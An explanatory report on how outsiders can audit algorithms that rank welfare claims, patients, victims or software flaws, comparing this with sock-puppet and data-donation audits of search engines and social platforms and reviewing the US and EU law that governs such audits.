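# Auditing AI systems that rank threats, cases or priorities from the outside

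## What a priority-ranking system does and what an outsider can see

A priority-ranking system is software that puts cases in order so that staff who cannot deal with all of them know which to take first. Emergency departments use such systems to sort patients by urgency (triage). Welfare agencies use them to pick claims for investigation, police forces to judge which victims of violence need protection soonest, and security teams to choose which software flaws to repair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a systematic assessment, often of whether a system meets preset criteria. An organisation can audit its own system with full access to it. An outsider, such as a journalist, a researcher or a patients' group, usually cannot read the code and often cannot see the cases either. A black-box audit uses only the system's inputs and outputs.

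How much an outsider can learn depends on the path a case takes. A hypothetical welfare office receives 1,000 benefit claims a week and has enough staff to check 100 for errors. One claim comes from a woman who shares a flat and earns irregular wages as a cleaner.

### From a claim form to a place in the order

A clerk enters a claimant's income, address and household size, and the software adds her earlier claims from the office's records. These are live inputs, meaning real cases as staff or sensors record them, and they can differ from the facts. If the clerk wrongly types "lives alone", the software scores her as someone who lives alone, and a test of the software will never catch the mistake.

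Real systems vary a good deal in the inputs they use. Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check in 2023 and has since taken it out of use. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, it used 15 data points from municipal records, covering address, housing, earlier benefits, assets and income. Rotterdam's model for selecting welfare recipients used 315 inputs. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, an investigation for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found that these included case workers' comments on people's physical appearance. It is much harder for an outsider to invent the comment a Rotterdam case worker would have made than to invent a plausible income.

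Some inputs are protected attributes, traits such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The Dutch General Equal Treatment Act covers race, gender, nationality, sexual orientation and marital status. Other inputs, such as language, can stand in for a protected attribute. According to Braun and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that selecting people as high risk by language amounts to indirect discrimination by origin.

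Official descriptions are an unreliable guide to which traits a system uses. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Re-examining benefit recipients* states that Rotterdam's algorithm processes no information on age. Braun and colleagues, who obtained the model itself, list age and gender among its inputs. The city rebuilt the model every year, so the two accounts may describe different versions, but someone who had only the register would have had no reason to ask whether any version used age.

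The software uses the inputs to calculate a priority score, the number or level that determines a case's place in the order. Suppose the cleaner's claim scores 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, like the one Rotterdam used, where a higher number means an error is more likely. Hospitals tend to use levels, and a lower number often means a more urgent case. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in three US emergency departments that takes a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and manner of arrival. It estimates the risk of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission, then applies thresholds to turn those risks into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5.

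A score of 0.71 does not by itself determine whether staff open the cleaner's file. This week it ranks her claim 112th, and staff stop at 100. The rank below which cases get no attention is called the cut-off. Either a fixed threshold or, as here, the number of staff can determine it. If twelve of the claims above hers had arrived a week later, then even with the same facts and score, her claim would have ranked 100th and someone would have opened her file.

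Rotterdam's stated cut-off does not match the number of people it reportedly selected. Braun and colleagues write that the city referred the top 10 percent of its roughly 30,000 recipients for investigation, or about 3,000 people, but also that it selected about 1,000 a year on average. The city's register entry may partly explain the difference, since it says Rotterdam fixed the number of invitations each year and could pass over people it had investigated recently. An auditor who relied on the 10 percent figure would misjudge who received a letter.

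### The decision, and what anyone learns afterwards

A person takes over claims above the cut-off. In Amsterdam, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. Staff could also refer applications that Smart Check had not flagged. In the hospitals that Levin and colleagues studied, nurses saw the recommended level with an explanation and could choose another. An audit of scores and an audit of decisions can therefore reach different results about the same system. Cen and Alur note that New York City's law on hiring software requires a yearly bias audit but does not specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring process.

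Investigators then find an error or they don't, and the office files the result. Outcome records are data on whom an office selected and what it found. In principle, people can use them to check whether the ranking was any good.

A ranking system can under-triage a case, rating it less urgent than it is, or over-triage it, rating it more urgent. Who is harmed depends on what a high rank leads to. For a patient, a high rank means faster care, so under-triage can kill the patient, while over-triage takes staff and beds from other people. In the welfare office, a high rank means an investigation, so over-triage harms the claimant and under-triage costs the public money.

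An auditor can't tell the two apart from a list of scores alone. After the three hospitals introduced their tool, the share of visits at the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent. This could be because nurses had been over-rating minor cases and the tool corrected them, or because the tool pushed some sick patients down the list. To find out which happened, an auditor needs a reference standard, the judgement or later outcome that the audit treats as the right answer. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors.

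Because triage has no gold standard, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, used later events to grade the five-level scale that most US emergency departments apply. They counted under-triage if a nurse put a patient at level 5 and the hospital then admitted that patient, and over-triage if a patient at level 2 or 3 needed fewer than two kinds of test or treatment. Across 5.3 million visits, they found 3.3 percent under-triage and 28.9 percent over-triage. This method assumes that the nurse could have known what the patient would need when the patient arrived. Also, a patient rated urgent may get more tests because of the rating, and those tests then make the rating look correct.

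Other studies use different standards. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence* (2026) treated a physician's assessment as the right answer, and nurses matched it for 53.1 percent of patients. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (2026) instead used the consensus of expert nurses as its main standard, with later outcomes as a supplement. Readers can learn little from a triage system's error rate unless they know which standard was used to calculate it.

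The welfare office learns the truth about the 100 claims its staff checked and nothing about the other 900, including the cleaner's. This is called the selective labels problem, where the truth is known only for the cases someone chose to investigate. Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated, so the training data had this gap before the model scored anyone. Hospitals have less of this problem because they eventually see nearly everyone who waits. Even so, Sax and colleagues left out patients who went home before a clinician saw them, and triage may have failed some of those patients.

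### Four positions an auditor may be in

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes what different auditors can usually see. An organisation's own teams have full access to the model and its training, regulators have partial or full access, and external researchers and civil-society groups have only black-box access, which lets them test the system's inputs and outputs. Outsiders often have even less access to triage systems, because many agencies don't allow such testing.

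Query access means that an auditor can submit their own cases and see the results. Cen and Alur define it formally in an earlier paper, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*. The auditor chooses inputs x₁, …, x_N and observes only f(x₁), …, f(x_N), where f is the system. At the welfare office, an auditor with this access could submit the cleaner's claim twice, changing only her sex. Two cases that are identical except for one detail are a matched pair, and they show whether that detail changes the result. The auditor could also submit an unchanged claim many times to find the noise floor, which is how much results differ when nothing relevant has changed. ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, can be tested this way, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) ran such a test for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

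Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least query access, partly because the answers are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That is reasonable for the score, as long as the auditor queries the same version that staff use, but it does not extend to whose claim gets checked. The office checks a claim only if fewer than 100 others that week score higher, so the result depends on f(x) for the cleaner and for everybody else. However many times auditors query f, they cannot tell where a score of 0.71 ranks without the week's live inputs, or at least their scores.

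An auditor with observation-only access can see scores or rankings the system has produced but cannot submit anything to it. Cen and Alur count watching a hiring algorithm rate job applicants as black-box access too, but an auditor who cannot choose the cases must look for two real ones that differ in only one respect, and such pairs are rare. Outsiders have this kind of access to the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It gives each publicly listed software flaw a probability that attackers will exploit it within 30 days, as the SANS Internet Storm Center explains. Anyone can look up the scores, but only a handful of people have the code and data behind them, according to CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws.

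An auditor who has only outcome records can see whom an agency selected and what it found, but not the scores or the software. Lighthouse Reports had such records for 6,129 people investigated over a Swedish parental benefit.

Some auditors have none of these. Eticas (2024), an auditing organisation, offered to examine VioGén, the Spanish interior ministry's system for rating the danger to women who report partner violence. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas turned to survivors and public data, as the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports.

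An auditor can have more than one of these kinds of access, and in rare cases gets far more. Rotterdam handed over its source code and eventually the trained model, after nearly two years of requests and negotiation. It was the only one of the dozens of cities contacted by Braun and colleagues to go that far.

### How triage differs from a search engine

Much of outside auditing developed through work on search engines and recommenders, systems that choose which posts, videos or products to show someone. Cen and Alur use Google Search as their everyday example of black-box access, in which a person types a query and reads what comes back. A triage system differs from these systems in five ways.

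| | Search engine | Triage or risk-ranking system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit inputs? | Anyone | Usually staff, sensors and official registers |
| Who sees the output? | Whoever typed the query | Usually the staff who act on it |
| Does the person ranked know? | A site's owner can search for the site | Often not |
| Does a test use up scarce help? | Hardly | Yes, if the test case joins the real queue |
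| Does anyone learn the right answer? | Users can open the results and judge | Late, imperfectly, and sometimes only for selected cases |

The right-hand column describes the usual case, with some exceptions. ChatGPT Health takes symptoms from anyone, and EPSS publishes its output. Smart Check is closer to the norm. It drew on the population register and the city's own files, so an outsider could not have tested it with an invented applicant unless the city first added that person to its records. On a social media platform, the same auditor could open a sock puppet, an automated account that poses as a user and records what the platform shows it.

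The third row matters because people who know that a system ranked them can complain, compare their results or pass them to an auditor. In Rotterdam, government-backed auditors found that citizens had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's site. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024) reports that victims of violence rarely knew of the VioGén algorithm's role in their cases. An auditor may therefore be unable to collect scores from the people who were ranked.

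Testing a live queue also takes attention away from real cases, a problem that search auditors never had to consider. If ten invented claims reach the welfare office's top 100, ten real ones go unchecked that week. Similarly, a healthy actor sent to an emergency department would take up a triage nurse's time while sick people wait. Auditors can avoid this problem by testing a copy of the software kept separate from the queue, but someone inside the organization has to provide it.

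Of the five differences, those in inputs and outputs cause the most problems for the usual methods, which assume that auditors can type in whatever they like and read the answer themselves. An outside auditor of a triage system needs to know which of those methods still work when other people supply the cases and see the results.

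## How search engines and recommenders are audited, and how far the results hold

Outsiders test ranking systems with methods adapted from field experiments on people. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent job applications under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare the responses. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed testing internet platforms in a similar way.

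SABRE, a flight-booking system that American Airlines owned, is an older case of a biased ranking. US travel agents were using it by the mid-1970s. American's staff learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list, so they chose sorting rules that put American's flights there. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight was often much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 US regulators required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria to anyone who asked. The agents could catch the bias because they saw the whole list and could judge which flight was best.

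One odd result proves much less on a modern platform, because it tailors results to each user. Sandvig and colleagues point out that many problems show up only in a systematic study of many results. Outside auditors therefore spend most of their effort collecting enough results under known conditions.

### Ways to collect the evidence

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, 25 of them on search, and sorted them by method using definitions from Sandvig and colleagues.

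The simplest method is scraping, in which a program submits the auditor's list of searches and saves the results in order. Repeating the searches on other days shows how stable the order is. A scrape is only informative if real users search for similar things. Many platforms also offer an API, through which programs can request data, but Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) warn in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that such data describe the content on a platform, not how the algorithm behaves.

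An auditor who wants to know what causes a difference can use sock puppets, which are accounts the auditor creates and controls. The auditor gives each account a history by having it watch or search for chosen things, changes one detail between accounts, and records what the platform shows each one. Because the auditor controls everything the accounts do, any difference beyond chance should come from that detail. The results apply to real people only if the accounts behave enough like them and the platform doesn't detect the accounts and treat them differently. Bandy uses a separate term, carrier puppet, for a fake user who affects the real system and perhaps other people. An invented patient in a real emergency queue would be a carrier puppet.

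Auditors can avoid the problem of unrealistic bots by using data from real users. Volunteers install a browser add-on that records what they see, or request their data from the platform under European data protection law and pass it on. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) used an add-on with 2,258 installations, which captured more than 16.7 million appearances of tweets in people's feeds. Donated data show what people received, but not what they would have received if one detail had been different. Collecting the data can also be costly and intrusive, and volunteers may differ from other users.

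In a crowdsourced audit, the auditor hires users to test the system. Sometimes the auditor also relies on them to spot problems, which is riskier. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in late 2025 in which 21 participants examined a search engine the researchers had built on a copy of Wikipedia. It could rank pages by matching keywords or with a neural network that took account of meaning. In one task, the researchers had manipulated the ranking. Participants identified many ways a ranking might harm people, but they came to trust the more convincing neural ranker and missed manipulations. Nurses who have come to trust a triage tool might likewise overlook a bad ranking.

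Bandy's list also includes obtaining and reading the code, which few outsiders can do for a triage system.

When the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research institute, reviewed these methods, regulators had not settled on any of them. The review found little agreement on what a regulator should inspect at a platform, or how to inspect it.

### Control accounts and the noise floor

To test whether a search engine treats men and women differently, an auditor can run the same search from two accounts that differ only in the user's sex. Results can differ even between identical accounts, so the auditor also needs two identical control accounts that search at the same moment. The disagreement between the controls is the noise floor, and only the excess over it could be due to the user's sex. If the test accounts share seven of ten results and the controls share eight, the excess is about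 one result.

Some of the noise comes from new content, which platforms add all the time. A platform may also be testing a feature on some users, and its servers in different places may hold different versions of the search index, as Hannak and colleagues found in a 2013 study of web search. To reduce this noise in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) ran all their bots from one location, directed them to servers in the same region, and kept the bots they were comparing within a few seconds of each other. They also ran several copies of each set-up, and subtracted the difference in results between copies from the difference between set-ups.

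The noise can be very large. Mosnar and colleagues had two new TikTok accounts do the same things at the same time, and their feeds were only about 10 percent similar. They measured similarity by hashtags, the topic labels that creators attach to videos, so two videos sharing two hashtags out of ten would score 20 percent. Without a control pair of identical accounts, an auditor who found 10 percent similarity between a man's feed and a woman's might report a very large effect of sex where there was none.

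### A search engine that ranks people

LinkedIn Talent Search is closer to a triage system than most audited platforms because it ranks people. A recruiter enters a job's requirements, gets an ordered list of candidates, and typically reads from the top. Behzad, Devic and colleagues audited it in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2026).

They could check the rankings against a 2019 explanation by LinkedIn's researchers of how the company reordered results by gender. If 40 percent of the candidates who match a search are women, women should hold 10 of the first 25 places and 20 of the first 50. In general, if p is a group's share of all matching candidates, the number of its members in the first k places should be pk rounded down or up, for any k.

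The full version of LinkedIn's recruiting product costs many thousands of dollars a year and is available only to established companies. The researchers used a $170-a-month version that showed at most 2,000 candidates a day and hid the details of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches, repeating many of the searches on five consecutive days. They had no record of candidates' gender, so they inferred it from first names, mostly using US Social Security data. When two of the researchers labelled 5,700 profiles by hand, the two sets of labels agreed 95 percent of the time.

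In nearly every search, women had a smaller share of the first 25 places than of the whole list. The gap narrowed further down the list and had almost disappeared by rank 100. LinkedIn had reported that the worse-represented gender in the first 100 places got, on average, about 99 percent of its expected share. Behzad and colleagues found a significantly larger shortfall in the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 places.

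That comparison rests on just 12 searches, the ones for which the researchers had almost complete lists. Its measure records only the worse-off group, so random errors in the gender labels would tend to make the ranking look less balanced than it is. But such errors would not easily explain why women were the worse-off group at every rank the researchers checked. Rounding doesn't explain the gap either. A group's share of the first three places, for example, can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, but women were still under-represented at the top after the researchers subtracted this unavoidable imbalance. LinkedIn may have changed its method since 2019, so the results don't prove that it is breaking its current rules.

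Behzad and colleagues also measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top k on one day who are no longer there on a later day. If 10 women are in the top 25 on Monday and 4 of them have gone by Tuesday, the churn for women is 0.4. In the top 25 and the top 50, churn was on average about 0.07 higher for women than for men, so for every 100 people of each gender, about seven more women dropped out. The cheaper product doesn't show who is looking for work, so the researchers could not tell whether people dropped out because the algorithm had reshuffled the list or because they had found jobs.

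Anyone who could see a welfare office's weekly list could measure churn too, and it would matter most around the cut-off.

The main weakness of the LinkedIn audit is that the researchers could not add candidates of their own. They tried to create synthetic profiles to test matched pairs, but LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks stopped them. They could therefore show that women ranked lower near the top, but not why. LinkedIn's score combines estimates of whether someone is qualified and whether they would reply to a recruiter, and an outsider can see neither estimate. In effect, the researchers had query access to the search box but could only observe the people being ranked. An auditor of a triage system who can't submit invented people is in a similar position, because people are that system's inputs.

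### Separating the algorithm from its users

A recommender's suggestions depend partly on what the user has already done. If someone who watches extreme videos gets more of them, the algorithm may be pushing that person towards extremes or reflecting tastes they already had.

Auditors can isolate an algorithm's effect by comparing its ranking with a simple alternative. In spring 2020, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recount, Bartley and colleagues ran four pairs of Twitter bots. One bot in each pair saw the personalised feed, while the other saw the newest tweets first. The bots did not interact with the tweets. The personalised feeds contained older and more popular tweets, and gave more space to a few of the accounts the bots followed. The comparison works if the two bots in a pair follow similar accounts, because their feeds then differ mainly in how Twitter orders the tweets.

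On YouTube, the user's choices are harder to remove. Haroon and colleagues used 100,000 sock puppets and found that the algorithm recommended videos that fitted a partisan user's politics. But their bots followed recommendations blindly, which real users don't do. In a 2023 simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, a user who always clicked the next recommendation saw more and more niche videos. When simulated users chose according to their own preferences, niche videos became less prominent.

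To find the algorithm's contribution, an auditor has to estimate what a person would have watched if the algorithm had made the choices, and compare that with what the person did watch. In 2024 Hosseinmardi and colleagues used what they called counterfactual bots to estimate the causal effect of YouTube's recommender. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite this study, along with another that used real browsing records, as evidence that the recommender is not the main driver of attention to ideologically extreme content. The bots that clicked blindly had given a quite different impression.

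Triage auditors face the same problem, since nurses can override the level that a tool recommends.

### Testing the audits on a simulated platform

Outsiders don't know how Twitter's algorithm really affects users, so an auditor who gets the wrong answer may never find out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti got around this by simulating a platform, where they could calculate the algorithm's true effect and measure how far off an audit would be.

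They used their volunteers' likes and retweets to train models that predict whether a user will like or retweet a tweet. They then simulated the feeds of 6,363 Twitter accounts, taken from a database of French political tweets, over 15 daily logins. For each login, they gathered the tweets that the accounts followed by the user had posted or retweeted in the previous 18 hours. To measure the algorithm's effect, they compared two feeds of these tweets, one with the tweets the user was most likely to like or retweet first, and the other with the newest first.

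Bots with too few friends missed much of this effect. With a realistic number of friends, the median tweet was 47 minutes old in the newest-first feed and 4.5 hours old in the ranked one, a gap of about 3.7 hours. For accounts with between 10 and 100 friends, the ages were 2.8 and 4.8 hours, so an auditor using such accounts would find a gap of only 2 hours. Bartley and colleagues' bots had followed fewer than 60 accounts each, whereas three-quarters of real users followed more than 150. (In one passage Bouchaud and Ramaciotti write that having few friends could lead an audit to overstate the algorithm's effect, but their figures for tweet age show the opposite.)

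Reading too little of the feed could exaggerate the effect. An auditor who looked at only the first ten tweets would find 40 percent less variety of authors in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. At realistic reading lengths (the volunteers' median session was 30 tweets), the difference was 30 percent.

The political results depended on how the researchers grouped users. Twitter's own researchers, using data from an experiment on nearly two million people, had concluded that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The simulation also seemed to favour the right when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti pooled all users. Tweets by far-right members of the French parliament appeared about 70 percent more often in the ranked feeds than in the newest-first ones. But when they divided users by political leaning, people mostly saw more of the politicians they agreed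 with. Far-left users saw 42 percent more tweets from communist members and 31 percent fewer from the centrist party LREM, though they also saw more from some far-right members, who shared their hostility to elites.

Even the direction of a result could depend on the measure. In the ranked feeds, far-left users saw 34 percent more tweets from the far-left party LFI, but about 10 percent fewer far-left users saw any LFI tweets. Averages could similarly mislead a triage auditor. If a tool under-triages older patients and over-triages younger ones, its average error might be close to zero.

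These figures apply to the simulation, not to Twitter. Twitter used many more signals than likes and retweets, and the simulated platform did not learn from how users responded to earlier recommendations. The simulated effects were also smaller, with politicians' tweets gaining between 12 and 108 percent, while Twitter's researchers had found gains of more than 100 percent and as high as 153 percent. The study is good evidence that these design choices can mislead an auditor, but it doesn't measure how far they distorted any earlier audit.

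### How design choices changed the results on YouTube

Audits of YouTube had contradicted each other, and two recent ones disagreed on whether its algorithm leaned left or right. Chandio and colleagues tested audit design choices on YouTube itself to see whether differences in method could explain the contradictions.

Each sock puppet watched 32 training videos to build a history and then one "seed" video. From there it followed recommendations ten steps deep, recording at least 40 recommended videos at each step. The researchers changed one choice at a time and compared how popular the recommended videos were, how many different channels they came from and how similar their topics were. The table gives the results for popularity. A negative number means results differed less between the two settings than between identical runs.

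| Choice that changed | Effect on average views per recommended video, after subtracting noise | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Niche or mainstream training videos | 0.8 to 1.8 million | Yes |
| Niche or mainstream seed video | 1.5 to 2.9 million | Yes |
| Clearing the watch history before collecting results | 2.7 million | Yes |
| First step or tenth step | 5.9 million | Yes |
| Logged-in account or browser cookies only | 0.05 million | No |
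| Watching more or less of each video (from 10 to 100 percent) | −1.0 to −0.3 million | No |
| Clicking on a video or loading its address | 0.02 million | No |

A single seed video had a larger effect on average than all 32 training videos together, which suggests that YouTube's recommendations depended heavily on the last video a user watched. The number of steps had an even larger effect. At the first step, recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views and came from a wide range of channels. By the tenth, the average was 6 million views and the range was narrower. Auditors could therefore conclude that YouTube promotes popular videos or that it leads users into a niche, depending on when they stopped.

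Knowing which choices made no significant difference could save auditors a lot of money and time. But the researchers compared only about four runs per setting, and some of the estimates are very imprecise. When they cut watching from 50 to 25 percent of each video, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million views. They could have missed an effect as large as that of some training videos.

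The two audits that disagreed on YouTube's politics used different seed videos, different ways of maintaining accounts and different watch times. On this evidence, the seed videos are more likely than the watch times to have caused the disagreement, but Chandio and colleagues did not repeat either audit to check.

### Repeating the TikTok audits

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce two sock puppet audits of TikTok, one by Boeker and Urman (2022) and one by Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). Both earlier teams had studied which user actions most affect the videos TikTok shows next. The attempt took about nine person-months over five months. One team had published incomplete code, and the other's link to its code no longer worked.

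For each test, Mosnar and colleagues opened two new accounts. One was a control, and they used the other to test a behavior such as liking videos on certain topics or watching them for longer. Each account went through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. Some tests used accounts in different countries. The researchers repeated a few tests with fresh accounts and got similar results.

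The earlier audits' main finding, that following a creator influenced the feed most, did not hold up. In 2025 watching had the strongest influence, and it was much stronger when a bot watched a video for four times its length. The earlier teams had found little further effect from watching more than 75 percent of a video. The noise had also grown, with feeds about 35 percent similar in Boeker and Urman's audit, compared with the 10 percent that Mosnar and colleagues found between identical accounts.

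The later researchers could not tell whether the algorithm or the content had changed, because the earlier teams had not released the videos their bots saw. The earlier methods may also have been at fault, since in some tests the bots spent less time on the videos they were meant to show interest in than on other videos.

The researchers also found a problem with their own bots that the audit results alone would not have revealed. After the audit, they requested the accounts' data from TikTok under European data protection law. The watch histories matched what the bots had done almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary people's accounts used only through the website, whereas likes and follows made in the mobile app did appear. TikTok's algorithm may never have used the bots' likes and follows. If so, watching may have appeared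 to be the strongest influence partly because it was the only action that TikTok recorded.

TikTok also banned five of the accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned bots so quickly that the researchers had to give up testing there.

As in the simulation, the choice of measure affected the results. When Mosnar and colleagues calculated the share of hashtags that two videos had in common, feeds in different countries were mostly about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared any hashtag, similarity was about 65 percent across countries and 80 to 90 percent within the United States. Location therefore seems to determine almost everything by the first measure, but to matter much less by the second.

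The results of a platform audit may therefore hold only for a few months, and only for accounts much like those the auditor used. Some risk-ranking systems also change quickly. Rotterdam rebuilt its welfare model every year, so an audit of one year's version might not have applied to the next.

### What these methods depend on

All of these audits relied on inputs that were easy and cheap to repeat. A single TikTok bot went through 1,000 videos, and a YouTube account cost Chandio and colleagues $8 a month. An auditor who can submit a case only once can't measure the noise floor, and so can't tell a real effect from chance. Repetition also lets an auditor rerun a test when an account gets banned or a setting turns out to be wrong.

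The auditors could also see the output, since a bot receives its own feed and volunteers can pass on theirs. When the output is only partly visible, much of the evidence becomes unusable. Because LinkedIn hid some profiles, Behzad and colleagues could use only 12 searches for their most precise comparison.

A fake user on a platform does little harm. Mosnar and colleagues' bots added a few views and likes to videos that were mostly popular already, and the researchers reversed whatever they could afterwards. Tests that reach people directly can do more harm. Sandvig and colleagues acknowledge that audit studies waste the time of innocent people, such as employers who read fake applications, and argue that this is acceptable only when the question is important enough. In their example, a Columbia business professor studying customer service sent New York restaurants a made-up complaint of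 food poisoning in 2001, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

ChatGPT Health meets all of these conditions, and testing it with invented patients does not make real patients wait longer. Amsterdam's Smart Check met none of them. Even if an outsider had got a fictitious applicant into the city's records, they would not have seen the score, and a city employee might have investigated someone who did not exist.

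## What the law lets an outside auditor do

Platforms commonly forbid fake accounts and scraping in their terms of service, so an outside auditor who uses either may break a contract. Consumer Reports' *Opening Black Boxes* lists anti-hacking law, contract law and copyright among the legal barriers to such audits in the United States. Triage systems raise mostly different problems. Outsiders can rarely scrape them, submitting a false case may be a crime, and the hospital or police force that holds the useful documents often has legal grounds to withhold them.

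### Scraping and fake accounts

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", or to use authorised access to obtain information that is off limits. For years it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms of service was enough to commit this crime. In 2016 a journalism organisation and four researchers, including Christian Sandvig, whose earlier work had brought audit studies to internet platforms, sued the government over the law. By 2020 the only remaining plaintiffs were the computer scientists Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove. They planned to post fake jobs and create fake job seekers on hiring websites to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates.

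In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia concluded that Wilson and Mislove's plan would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The judge read the act to mean that users act without authorization only when they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password. Wilson and Mislove would create their own log-ins and pay any fees, so they would not bypass a gate. The judge reasoned that terms of service are long and change often, and that enforcing them through criminal law would let every website define its own crimes.

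The ruling leaves auditors open to civil claims, and the judge did not decide whether using false or borrowed business details to pass a site's checks would be a crime. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) points out that courts outside the District of Columbia do not have to follow the ruling.

The US Supreme Court also read the CFAA narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren had permission to search a police database and used it to look up a licence plate for an improper purpose. The court held that he had not broken this law because he was allowed to enter that part of the system, whatever his purpose. It added that the government's broader reading could make criminals of people who use a pseudonym on Facebook.

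Van Buren v. United States did not settle what counts as a gate. According to ZwillGen, one footnote leaves open whether only technical barriers count. Lawfare notes that another suggests the test may depend on authentication, such as a password. An auditor whose invented profile a website accepts therefore has a stronger legal position than one who gets in with someone else's documents.

In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify federal charges. A later administration can withdraw this policy more easily than Congress can change a statute. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the policy does not affect civil suits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

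EU law makes a similar distinction. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish people who break through a security measure to enter a system without permission. Its preamble says that a breach of terms of service should not be the only basis for a prosecution. Member states can have stricter laws, so an auditor needs to check the law of the country concerned.

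### Contract claims and closed accounts

A platform can also sue an auditor for breach of contract. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that had used a scraping tool to collect tweets from ten reinstated accounts. X said CCDH's reports had led advertisers to pause their spending, which cost it at least tens of millions of dollars.

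In March 2024 a federal court in California dismissed X's contract claim because of problems with the damages X sought. According to the order, which FindLaw publishes, X lost advertisers because of what CCDH wrote, and would have had no such loss if CCDH had scraped the site but published nothing. CCDH also could not have foreseen these losses when it accepted the terms of service in 2019, before Elon Musk bought the company and let banned users return. The court did not decide CCDH's other argument, that banning this kind of scraping would violate public policy. It also dismissed X's CFAA claim because X had not adequately alleged a loss, according to the order's conclusion, reproduced in *Court Strikes Breach of Contract Claims by Musk-Led X* (legalpdf, 2024).

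X appealed. The case was argued on 30 September 2026 and is awaiting a decision, according to the Knight Institute's case page, *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that the judges seemed sceptical of X's claims. But if CCDH wins only on the question of damages, auditors still won't know whether a platform can enforce a ban on scraping.

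A platform can also shut an auditor out. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts behind New York University's Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising through a browser add-on that recorded the advertisements its volunteers saw. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy* (2021), Facebook's Mike Clark called the data collection unauthorised scraping and linked the decision to the company's privacy obligations under a Federal Trade Commission order. The researchers, Edelson and McCoy, replied in *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts* that they collected identifying information only about advertisers and that Facebook was using privacy as a pretext.

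Two days after Facebook's statement, Samuel Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected part of the company's explanation in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that the order did not require the ban, which Facebook had by then acknowledged. The Hill's *FTC hits Facebook over ‘inaccurate’ explanation for banning researchers* also quotes him as saying that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had still been able to stop the data collection without a court ruling.

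### Asking a platform for its data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers some rights to data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can obtain non-public data if they need it to study "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. A delegated act, a set of detailed rules from the European Commission, put this procedure into effect in October 2025.

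Researchers apply to a national regulator, not to the platform, and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A newspaper without a research partner would struggle to qualify. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

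It remains unclear how much of a ranking system researchers can obtain this way. Article 40(4) neither mentions source code nor rules it out (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026). Regulators have a stronger power under Article 40(3), which lets them demand an explanation of how a recommender is designed and works.

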